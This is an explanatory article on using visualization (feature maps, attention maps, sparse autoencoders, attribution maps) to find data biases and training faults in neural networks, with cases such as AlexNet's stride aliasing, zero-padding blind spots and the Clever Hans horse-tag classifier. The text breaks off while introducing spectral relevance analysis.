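# Using visualization to find data biases and training faults in neural networks and to compare architectures

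## What can be seen inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples, the training procedure and the architecture (the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect), but they don't write the rules that the finished network uses to separate cows from horses or pick the next word of a sentence. Those rules end up spread across the weights, and even AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 60 million weights. Visualization methods turn what happens inside such a network into pictures, plots or sentences that a person can inspect.

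Engineers use these methods to find data biases, find training faults and compare architectures. A data bias is a regularity in the training data that will not hold where the model is used, such as grass behind nearly every cow. A training fault is an error in preprocessing, design settings, labels or procedure that leaves a defect in the trained model. Comparing architectures shows what one design does better or worse than another. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) treats comparison as a separate task from debugging, because it often starts from several models that all work reasonably well.

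Most visualizations are built from activations, the numbers that a unit or layer computes for a given input. Anyone with access to a trained network can feed it an input and record the activations at any layer. The meaning of these numbers depends on the architecture, and the most important architectures for images and text are the convolutional network and the transformer.

### Filters and feature maps

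A convolutional network processes an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through an example with a "photograph" of nine pixels and a filter of four weights:

```
image      filter     feature map
0 1 2      0 1        19 25
3 4 5      2 3        37 43
6 7 8
```

The filter starts over the top left corner, where it covers the pixels 0, 1, 3 and 4. Multiplying each pixel by the weight over it and adding the products gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. One step to the right, the filter covers 1, 2, 4 and 5 and gives 25. The two positions in the row below give 37 and 43. The resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map.

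Those weights are arbitrary, but the two-weight filter [1, −1] detects vertical edges. It subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel to its right. On a white image with a black band down the middle, it produces 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns back to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, every output is 0, because the filter doesn't detect horizontal edges. Training can find such a filter without anyone designing it. In the chapter's example, training starts from random weights, uses only the image and the desired output, and reaches roughly [1.04, −0.93] after ten rounds of adjustment.

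After filtering, a convolutional network usually sets negative values to zero, and it often shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so its units depend on larger regions of the image. If a second 2×2 filter ran over the feature map above, its single output would depend on all nine pixels. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first layer typically responds to edges and coloured blobs, later layers respond to general shapes and parts of objects, and the end of the network gives a probability for each class. A feature map keeps the layout of the image, so an engineer can draw it as a greyscale picture and see where a filter responds.

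### Tokens and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Sentences are split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 37,000 entries for English and German. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a learned list of 512 numbers in the basic model. The network adds a second list to the embedding to encode the token's position, since the rest of the computation would otherwise ignore word order.

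The tokens then exchange information through attention. The layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, from each token's current numbers. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with every token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the update is the sum of all the values multiplied by their weights. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in a key and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. Suppose the token "it" has scaled scores of 2 for "cow", 1 for "grass" and 0 for "ate". Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the update to "it" consists mostly of the value computed from "cow".

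Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such computations, called heads, side by side in each layer. A small network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token's existing activations, so the activations at any depth are the token's original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied almost the same design to images. Its vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide yields N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224-pixel square cut into 16-pixel patches yields 196. An extra token, which belongs to no patch, collects the information for the final classification. Convolution ties each unit to a neighbourhood, whereas any patch in a vision transformer can draw on any other from the first layer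 onward, and the model has to learn from its data which patches lie next to each other.

### Kinds of display

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, separates two easily confused questions: what a network, or a part of it, has learned to respond to in general, and which part of a particular example was responsible for a particular response.

The simplest way to show what a unit generally responds to is to display the examples that activate it most strongly. The engineer runs a large dataset through the network, ranks the inputs by the unit's activation, and looks at the top of the list. The alternative is to synthesise an image through activation maximization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. Without a constraint that favours natural-looking images, the result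 is mostly high-frequency noise.

Each display makes up for a weakness in the other. Real examples are varied and realistic, but they don't separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Synthesised images can isolate the cause but may show only one side of it. In one case from *Feature Visualization*, a single synthesised image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthesised images, some without eyes, suggested that it detected fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this second interpretation and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

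This treatment does not work for some units. The same article shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation is that networks store more features than they have units, with each feature represented by a direction in activation space, which combines many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover these combinations. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from the nonzero entries, each of which activates one item in a learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective, which is to minimize the average of ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the rebuilding error, ‖z‖₁ is the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. People then interpret each dictionary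 item, or SAE feature, from the inputs that activate it most.

The dictionary is a general inventory of what the model has learned, while the few features active on one input describe what was present in that case. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role, so a feature's presence doesn't show that the model used it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relays the advice to back up top-activating examples with controlled interventions on the feature.

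Two-dimensional projections also help mainly with the general question of what can be seen inside a trained network. A program plots each embedding or list of activations as a point on a plane, keeping items that were close in hundreds of dimensions close together where possible. Hohman and colleagues report that users look for near neighbours, clusters and meaningful directions. No flat plot can preserve all the original distances, so a striking cluster needs to be checked in the full data.

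A single decision is usually visualized with an attribution map, a heatmap that scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output. The most basic kind shows how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, distribute the output score backwards through the layers to the pixels. Different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which some maps were insensitive to the model's weights. Such a map may outline the object in the picture regardless of how the network uses it.

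An attention map shows the weights that one token assigns to all the others, drawn over the sentence or image. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that individual attention heads appeared to perform different tasks, some related to grammar. These maps show how the model weighted its input at one step, which is only part of its computation. For example, a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Researchers have argued for years about how far attention explains a prediction.

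The newest displays are written descriptions. In methods such as natural language autoencoders, a language model receives the activations recorded at some point in another model and describes in words what they represent. Researchers usually start the describing model as a copy of the one under study. Each description covers one moment in one input. Their readability is also a risk, because a plausible description may be a good guess from context. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 result that standard benchmarks for such descriptions can be solved without access to the target model's activations.

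Most of these methods are recent, but researchers were already analysing the internal representations of small networks in the 1980s and early 1990s. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus popularised visualization for modern image networks in 2014, and others soon found single units in text models that tracked quotation marks or line length. Work on transformers from 2017 brought attention maps and a dispute over how to interpret them. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from models with billions of weights, and automated labelling had begun to replace manual inspection, which is impractical at that size.

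### Why a good test score can hide a fault

Engineers normally judge a model by its accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training. They usually make this set by splitting one collection at random, so the test data has the same peculiarities as the training data.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original data (shape, location and the number of white pixels), so no test drawn from that data can show which one the network learned.

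Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on how common pneumonia was there.

A cue like the metal token is called spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines such cues by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the correct answer beyond what the core part provides during training, but adds none in deployment. Suppose 95 of every 100 cow photographs in a collection show grass, and no other photographs do. A rule that detects only grass will find 95% of the cows in a random test set and none of the cows on beaches. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation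 for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can be high while accuracy on certain subgroups is unacceptably low.

Test scores can also fail to reveal training faults, for a different reason. If the same faulty script processes both the training and the test images, the score may be lower than it could have been, but nobody has the better score to compare it with. Equal scores can also hide differences between architectures. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, by design, could not have used the location shortcut in the star-and-moon task. On the original test set, it might have scored no better than the network that did use it.

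Testing on deliberately different data would expose many of these problems, but someone first has to think of what to change. Moving the stars is an obvious test only if they already suspect that location matters, and a display can lead them to suspect it.

### From a display to a repair

If the attribution maps of a cow classifier are brightest on the grass, this suggests that the classifier uses grass as a cue for cows. The engineer then counts how many cow photographs in the training data contain grass and how many other photographs do. If a visualization instead points to a design problem, such as filters that never respond to anything, the engineer checks the settings and the preprocessing code.

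An intervention tests the hypothesis by changing the suspected cause and little else. The engineer might replace the grass with sand and see whether the score for "cow" drops, or leave the image alone and set the activation of a grass feature to zero. Edited images look odd, and a network may respond to that oddness, so the engineer can also make a change of similar size somewhere irrelevant as a control. If the hypothesis is right, the control should have much less effect.

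For text, *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious cues in classifiers, adds a simple check before this step. For example, if a classifier of customer reviews is suspected of treating the word "refund" as a sign of a negative review, the check collects the positive reviews that mention refunds and counts how often the classifier labels them negative. If that rate is significantly higher than among comparable reviews without the word, the method proceeds to the more demanding test, which requires generating altered versions of the texts.

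After confirming a cue or fault, the engineer changes the data or the design, for example by adding images of cows on beaches or correcting a setting, and usually retrains the model. The engineer then needs to measure accuracy on examples where the cue would predict the wrong label, where accuracy should rise, and on the ordinary test set, where it may fall because the model has lost a cue that worked there.

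Published cases vary in how much of this sequence they complete, which affects what can be concluded from them. A study that skips the intervention can't rule out that the grass has no effect on the answer, even if it is visible in the display and present in the activations. The final measurement is needed to check whether the retrained classifier now relies on another cue, such as fences.

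## Faults in convolution settings: AlexNet and a traffic-light detector

The settings engineers choose for a convolutional network before training include the filter size, the stride (how many pixels a filter moves at each step) and the padding (extra values added around a map so that filters can be centered on its border). Training adjusts the weights to work around these settings but can't change them, so a poor choice usually lowers accuracy somewhat without causing an obvious failure. By looking at filters and activations, researchers found a poor stride in AlexNet and a padding fault in a traffic-light detector.

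### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with an error rate of 16.4% against about 26% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know why AlexNet worked and how to improve it. Engineers could already draw first-layer filters as small pictures, because those weights apply directly to pixels. The weights of later layers apply to feature maps, so viewers learn very little from pictures of them.

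Zeiler and Fergus therefore used a deconvnet (short for deconvolutional network), which runs a trained network backwards from a single activation. They put an image through the network, picked one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then worked down to the pixels, repeating three steps at each layer:

1. **Unpool.** Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, so the deconvnet needs a record of where that value was, called a switch. If a block held 1, 7, 3 and 2, the switch marks the position of the 7. On the way back, the reconstructed value goes to that position and zeros fill the other three.
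2. **Rectify.** The deconvnet sets negative values to zero, as the network does on the way up.
3. **Filter.** The deconvnet applies transposed versions of the learned filters, which spread each value over the patch it came from, in proportion to the weights. In the nine-pixel example of the previous section, keeping only the activation of 19 would put 19 times the filter (0, 19, 38 and 57) onto the four pixels in the top left corner.

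The result looks like a small piece of the original image, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations of each feature map this way, next to the image patches that produced them. The projections showed that one map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, although its patches seemed to have nothing in common.

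They checked the projections with an occlusion test. They slid a grey square across an image and recorded, at each position, the total activation of the strongest fifth-layer map and the probability of the correct class. When the square covered the structure shown in the projection, the map's activation dropped sharply, so the projection had located what the map responded to. But the strongest map did not always matter most for the classification. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", it responded to text on the car, while the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. In another photograph, when the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

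Later work found limits to what a deconvnet can explain. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that, apart from the rectifying step, a deconvnet is equivalent to backpropagation, the standard way of computing how a small change in each pixel would change an activation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributed the clear pictures largely to that step, which makes the deconvnet recover parts of the input image more or less regardless of the class. A recent survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), lists the same weakness. A deconvnet is therefore a poor way to find out why a network classified an image as "dog" rather than "cat". This weakness matters less for the diagnosis of AlexNet, which concerned how much image detail the early layers preserved.

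### Aliasing from a stride of 4

AlexNet's first layer has 11×11-pixel filters and a stride of 4. Zeiler and Fergus saw that its filters covered very fine and very broad patterns, with little in between. Some filters were dead, meaning they had learned nothing useful. Zeiler and Fergus also saw artifacts in the second layer's projections, which they attributed to aliasing. Aliasing occurs when samples of a pattern are so sparse that they match a different, coarser pattern.

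Suppose an image contains stripes whose brightness rises and falls every 5 pixels. A filter that detects them would, if applied at every pixel, produce a feature map that also rises and falls every 5 pixels. With a stride of 4, the network computes only every fourth value. The values below follow a cosine wave with a peak of 1, and the second row shows what stripes with a period of 20 pixels would produce:

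```
pixel                0      4      8     12     16     20
5-pixel stripes   1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00
20-pixel stripes  1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00
```

The rows are identical, so no later layer can tell from these values whether the stripes were fine or broad. With a stride of 2, they differ:

```
pixel                0      2      4      6      8     10
5-pixel stripes   1.00  -0.81   0.31   0.31  -0.81   1.00
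20-pixel stripes  1.00   0.81   0.31  -0.31  -0.81  -1.00
```

A network generally preserves a pattern if it takes more than two samples per period. At a stride of 4, it takes 1.25 samples of each 5-pixel stripe, while at a stride of 2 it takes 2.5. A stride of 2 reduces aliasing but doesn't eliminate it, because stripes narrower than 4 pixels would still cause it.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. In the new pictures, the first-layer filters were more distinct, fewer were dead, and the second layer no longer showed the artifacts. These pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the deconvnet projects back through the first layer's stride, and a large stride can itself add a regular grid to the projection. The more important check was whether the new network classified images better.

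Zeiler and Fergus also found a training fault by drawing the first-layer filters during training. A few filters had grown so large that they dominated the rest. To fix this, they computed each filter's root mean square (the square root of the average squared weight) and, whenever it exceeded 0.1, scaled the filter's weights to bring it back to 0.1. They called this crucial, especially in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128, but they gave no error rate for a network trained without it.

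### How much the new stride helped

Zeiler and Fergus trained their own copy of AlexNet, which came within 0.1 percentage points of the published error. They then trained the revised network on the same 1.3 million images and compared the two on 50,000 other images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring.

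| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

The drop in top-5 error amounts to about 800 fewer mistakes. It can't be attributed to the first-layer change alone, because the revised network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had sparse ones because it was split across two graphics processors. Even within the first layer, filter size and stride changed together. Top-5 error fell further, to 16.0%, when Zeiler and Fergus enlarged the middle layers, an idea that did not come from the pictures of the first two layers.

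*Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) came closer to a fair comparison by training an AlexNet-like network and a Zeiler-Fergus-like network with the same code and procedure. But the networks also differed in the stride of the second layer and in the number of filters. The AlexNet-like network had 64 filters in the first layer and 256 in the third, while the other had 96 and 512. A clean test would require training four networks, one for each combination of filter size and stride, with everything else fixed. Without that test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the pictures pointed to a plausible fault and that a set of changes including the repair made the network better.

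The smaller stride also requires more computation, because the revised first layer produces maps of 110×110 values, about four times as many as with a stride of 4. Chatfield and colleagues used a larger stride in the second layer of their version to keep the running time reasonable.

### Lines in the feature maps of a traffic-light detector

The second case, described in *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020), began with a publicly available detector that found a small but clear traffic light in one frame of a road video and missed it completely in the next. Between the frames, the car had moved forward and the scene had shifted vertically by a small amount. People often assume that such a shift will barely affect a convolutional network, since the network applies the same filters at every position.

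For small objects, this detector uses the 512 feature maps of its eleventh convolutional layer to score each of 45×80 positions as "traffic light" or "background". It is hard to inspect 512 maps for every image, so the researchers averaged them, both over filters and over all the test images. Averaging largely cancels out objects that appear in different places and makes anything that recurs in the same place clearer. The averages contained straight lines that matched nothing in the road scenes.

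Road scenes also have a recurring layout, with the street at the bottom, which makes an average harder to interpret. To remove the scene, the researchers fed the detector an image made only of zeros. A blank image should produce a flat map, so any lines must come from the network. The first layer's average map was flat. The second layer's was flat except for a frame one pixel wide, which grew thicker in the following layers. Around the eighth layer, the lines became pronounced and began to spread inwards.

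The cause was the padding. A 3×3 filter centred on a border pixel needs values from beyond the border, which are usually set to zero. In the first layer this doesn't affect a blank image, which is also zero. But each filter also adds a learned constant to its output, so the maps that reach the second layer generally aren't zero, and their zero padding creates an artificial edge. Each later layer filters the effects of this edge and adds another frame of zeros.

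In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general procedure with several baseline inputs. Constant black, grey or white images expose faint lines and grids. Random noise keeps all parts of the network active without showing it any object, and averaging over several noise images makes the artifacts easier to see. A simple shape on a plain background shows how an artifact affects the response to an object. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, one such shape produced nine separate areas of activation in a late layer. The distance between them equalled the layer's dilation factor, which is the spacing between the weights of a filter.

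### Blind spots and mirror padding

Line artifacts in a feature map are harmless if they don't affect the network's output, but in the traffic-light detector they did. On the blank image, they raised the "background" score and lowered the "traffic light" score in a band near the top, which suggested that the detector would miss lights there.

Alsallakh and colleagues tested this by moving traffic lights within images. In one real scene, a clearly visible light inside the band scored only 7%, far below the detection threshold. When they shifted the whole image up or down so that the light left the band, the score became high. They then mapped the scores for a series of images, each with a single light in a different place, and found that the detector failed exactly where the band lay. Because only the light's position changed, these tests are much stronger evidence than the lines themselves.

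The repair was to replace the zeros with mirror padding, which copies values from just inside the border. For a row of three values, the two methods give:

```
original row         3  5  2
zero padding      0  3  5  2  0
mirror padding    3  3  5  2  2
```

With mirror padding, a constant map stays constant, so no artificial edge appears. The lines largely disappeared, and the modified detector found lights in the former blind spots. The researchers then retrained it with the original procedure and measured average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of lights that the detector finds. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

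| Required overlap | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

With mirror padding, average precision at the common threshold of 0.50 rose by about 7.4 percentage points. This gain is easier to attribute than AlexNet's because the comparison changed only the padding, and the researchers had already shown how zero padding caused misses. The table has only one result for each method, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Lights near the right and bottom borders remained difficult to detect even with mirror padding. Zero padding is still popular partly because training and use can be up to 50% faster than with some alternatives.

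### The unused column of padding

The right and bottom borders differed from the other two because the network did not use the padding evenly. Consider a 3×3 filter with a stride of 2, one column of padding on each side, and a map 224 columns wide. Padding makes the map 226 columns wide, here numbered 0 to 225:

```
map width 224     padded columns 0 to 225
  first position  columns 0, 1, 2         includes the left padding
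  last position   columns 222, 223, 224   column 225 is never used

map width 225     padded columns 0 to 226
  first position  columns 0, 1, 2         includes the left padding
  last position   columns 224, 225, 226   includes the right padding
```

At a width of 224, another step of 2 would take the filter past the edge, so the padding on the right goes unused. The same happens to the padding at the bottom. Adding one pixel to the image's width and height fixes both problems.

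ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, halves the width of its feature maps five times. An input 224 pixels wide, the standard size for ImageNet since AlexNet, shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7. The width is even before every halving, so the network leaves padding unused each time. An input 225 pixels wide shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and then 8, and the network uses all the padding. In general, a network with five halvings like these uses all the padding only if its input is 1 pixel wider than a multiple of 32.

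Alsallakh and colleagues looked for the effects in ResNet-50's weights. For each 3×3 layer, they computed the mean patch, the average of the 3×3 windows the filters are applied to, and the mean kernel, the average of the filters. In a network trained at 224 pixels, the patches entering the layers with a stride of 2 had too many zeros in their top row and left column. In the last of these layers, which reduces a width of 14 to 7, one of the seven windows in each row includes the left padding, and none includes the right. The mean kernels of these layers were similarly lopsided. In a network trained at 225 pixels, the patches and kernels were both close to symmetrical.

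This comparison matters because lopsided kernels do not always indicate a fault. Handwritten digits, for example, contain many vertical strokes, and filters may learn to match them. If the images had caused the asymmetry in ResNet-50, adding a single row and column of constant pixels should not have removed it.

The effect on accuracy was small. When Alsallakh and colleagues trained five ImageNet classifiers at both sizes, ResNet-50 improved from 75.65% to 76.01%, and the other four gained between 0.30 and 0.61 percentage points. The extra pixels carried no information about the image. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gains, because all five models improved.

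Zero padding can also act as a signal. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared each filter's activations at the borders with its activations elsewhere. In ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and GoogLeNet, about 2% of the filters distinguished the padding from ordinary edges in the image. Switching only the 81 filters of this kind in ResNet-50 to a form of mirror padding raised the average probability that the network gave to "cheetah" by about 10% and lowered the probability for "drum" by 9%. Switching 81 randomly chosen filters from the same layers had little effect on most classes, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the result.

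However, the two versions of the network gave different final answers for only 67 of the 5,000 images whose scores changed most. Padding had a weak influence on many classes in this classifier, whereas it became a cue for aeroplanes in a classifier discussed in the next section.

### The same settings in 2025 and 2026

These faults persist in models that people still download and build on. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) found lopsided mean kernels in the pretrained ResNets of TorchVision, a standard software library. Most were at or near the layers that shrink the maps. Training ResNet-50 at 225 pixels reduced the asymmetry, as did three other remedies, including anti-aliasing and a padding method that treats values beyond the border as missing.

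They also retrained a network that labels every pixel of an image, using the missing-value padding. Its standard accuracy score rose only from 60.5% to 60.7%. But the share of pixels that kept the same label when the image was shifted rose from 95.42% to 98.06%, and the share for mirrored images rose from 91.42% to 93.61%. The standard score did not reflect most of this improvement because it does not measure whether labels stay the same when the image is shifted or mirrored.

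The arithmetic of uneven padding also applies to YOLO26, an object detector that Ultralytics released in January 2026. In *YOLO26*, Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026) traced the detector's design from its source code and found that it opens with two 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 2, followed by three more layers that halve the maps. Ultralytics's code adds one pixel of padding for such filters and uses the software's default padding type, zeros. An image 640 pixels wide shrinks to 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20, so the padding on the right goes unused at every step.

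Adding one pixel to the image width would create a mismatch in YOLO26. A width of 641 would produce maps 41 and 21 columns wide, and YOLO26 later doubles the smaller map to join it to the larger one, so it would have to join 42 columns to 41. Another type of padding would avoid this problem. The arithmetic shows that YOLO26 meets the conditions for lopsided kernels, but finding out whether it has blind spots would take the kind of test that exposed them in the traffic-light detector.

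*AdaSpot* (2026) finds the exact moment of events in sports video by examining selected regions of each frame in high resolution. Zero padding weakened activations near the edge of the frame, so the system avoided regions there even when they contained the tennis ball. This did not happen in any experiment with replicate padding, which repeats the border values. Padding mattered less in *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025), which tested networks that sharpen low-resolution images. The networks learned to compensate for border errors about equally well with every padding method, although zero padding left a slightly higher overall error.

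Large early strides remain a problem for fine detail. *YOLO26-RD* (2026) adapts YOLO26 to find road damage, including cracks 0.5 to 1.1 pixels wide, which strided convolutions can lose. It replaces two early strided convolutions with a step that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which shrinks the feature map without discarding values. The next convolution then has four times as many channels to process.

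Vision transformers have a version of the stride problem. Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches is equivalent to applying 16×16 filters with a stride of 16, and shifting the grid by a few pixels changes which pixels share a token. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran a model on four positions of the grid, realigned the outputs and averaged them. This raised the accuracy score on street scenes from 52.90 to 53.53, but processing took about four times as long. Averaging over four ordinary image shifts reached 53.22, so only about half of the gain came from choosing the shifts to fit the patch grid. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) instead changes the architecture. It computes the early convolutions at every pixel and removes the finest patterns before shrinking the maps, so they can't turn into false coarse patterns.

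## Horse photographs recognised by their source tag

A poor stride or padding method usually lowers a network's accuracy on its test set. A data bias can raise it, because a spurious cue also predicts the right label in the test images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe an image classifier that recognised many horse photographs by a source tag, a small piece of copyright text near the edge of the picture. They compared it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons.

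### Two classifiers with similar scores

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. A photograph can belong to several of its 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers with very different designs.

One was a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier. It describes the edges around many points in a photograph, compares these descriptions with 256 typical patterns from the training images, and records the deviations in a long list of numbers, the Fisher vector. It makes one list for the whole image, one for each of three strips and one for each quarter, and joins the eight lists. To score a class, it multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds the results.

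The other model was a convolutional network already trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned it by continuing its training on PASCAL photographs. The table gives the average precision of both models.

| Class | Fisher vector model | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

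The network was far better than the other model at recognising sheep, but the two scored nearly the same on horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, had already found from attribution maps that the two had not learned equally well what a horse looks like, despite their similar scores.

### Dividing a score among the pixels

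Both studies used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes this score backwards through the layers. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. In the basic method nothing is gained or lost on the way, so the relevance R of all the pixels p sums to the output f(x):

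Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

To state the rule for one step, let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit i to unit j, which is the activation of i multiplied by the weight between them. Unit i then receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where the sum over k covers every unit that feeds j. Consider a tiny network with three neurons (A, B and an output) and two pixels, one from a source tag and one from a horse:

```
tag pixel = 3        horse pixel = 1

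A      = 1×tag + 1×horse = 3 + 1 =  4
B      = 0×tag + 2×horse = 0 + 2 =  2
output = 2×A   + 1×B     = 8 + 2 = 10
```

A contributed 8 of the output of 10 and B contributed 2, so their relevances are 8 and 2. The tag supplied three quarters of A's activation, so it receives 6 of A's 8, and the horse receives the other 2. B depends only on the horse, so the horse also receives B's 2. The tag's total is 6 and the horse's is 4, which again sum to 10.

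The most basic kind of attribution map, based on small changes to each pixel, would rank the horse pixel above the tag pixel. Raising the horse pixel by 1 raises the output by 4, while raising the tag pixel by 1 raises it by 2. LRP ranks the tag pixel higher because that pixel supplied more of the network's actual score.

Negative weights make the rule unstable. If a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, they sum to 0.01, and the rule turns a relevance of 1 into scores of 500 and −499. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator, but the pixel scores then no longer sum exactly to the output. Bach and colleagues found that this variant gave the best maps for the Fisher vector model. For the network, they and Lapuschkin's team used a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Part of the difference between the two models' maps could therefore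 come from the variants, which is one reason to check the maps by changing the images.

### Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car

On horse photographs, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where the researchers found a source tag. About one fifth of the horse images in the collection had such a tag, all from the same horse-themed picture site. Apparently nobody had noticed this in the years the collection had been used as a benchmark.

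When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the source tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly found no horse in it, but classified it as a horse after they pasted the tag into the corner. The meadow was in both versions, so it can't explain the change.

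The published edits cover only a few pictures, but results on unedited photographs are consistent with them. The Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of horses with a tag than without one, while the tag made little difference for the network. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later examined the same class with another explanation method and also identified the watermark as a cue with high certainty.

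Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the model also had to use other cues. Many of these pictures came from show-jumping events, and the model's maps highlighted the hurdles. For boats, the model relied on the water. It classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", whereas the network still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline.

The researchers measured this reliance on background across all classes using the boxes that PASCAL's annotators had drawn around each object. They divided the average positive relevance of pixels outside the box by the average inside it. A ratio of 0.25, for example, means a typical background pixel counted a quarter as much as a typical object pixel. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector model.

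Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the Fisher vector model keeps separate numbers for each part of the image, which makes it easy to learn a large weight for a pattern that always appears in the same corner. The other is that the network had already learned what horse-like animals look like from training on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two models differed in both architecture and training data. Training the same network on PASCAL alone would show how much of its resistance to the tag came from ImageNet.

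### Sorting the maps into strategies

Looking through thousands of maps by hand is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only needs to inspect a few from each group. It has four main steps:

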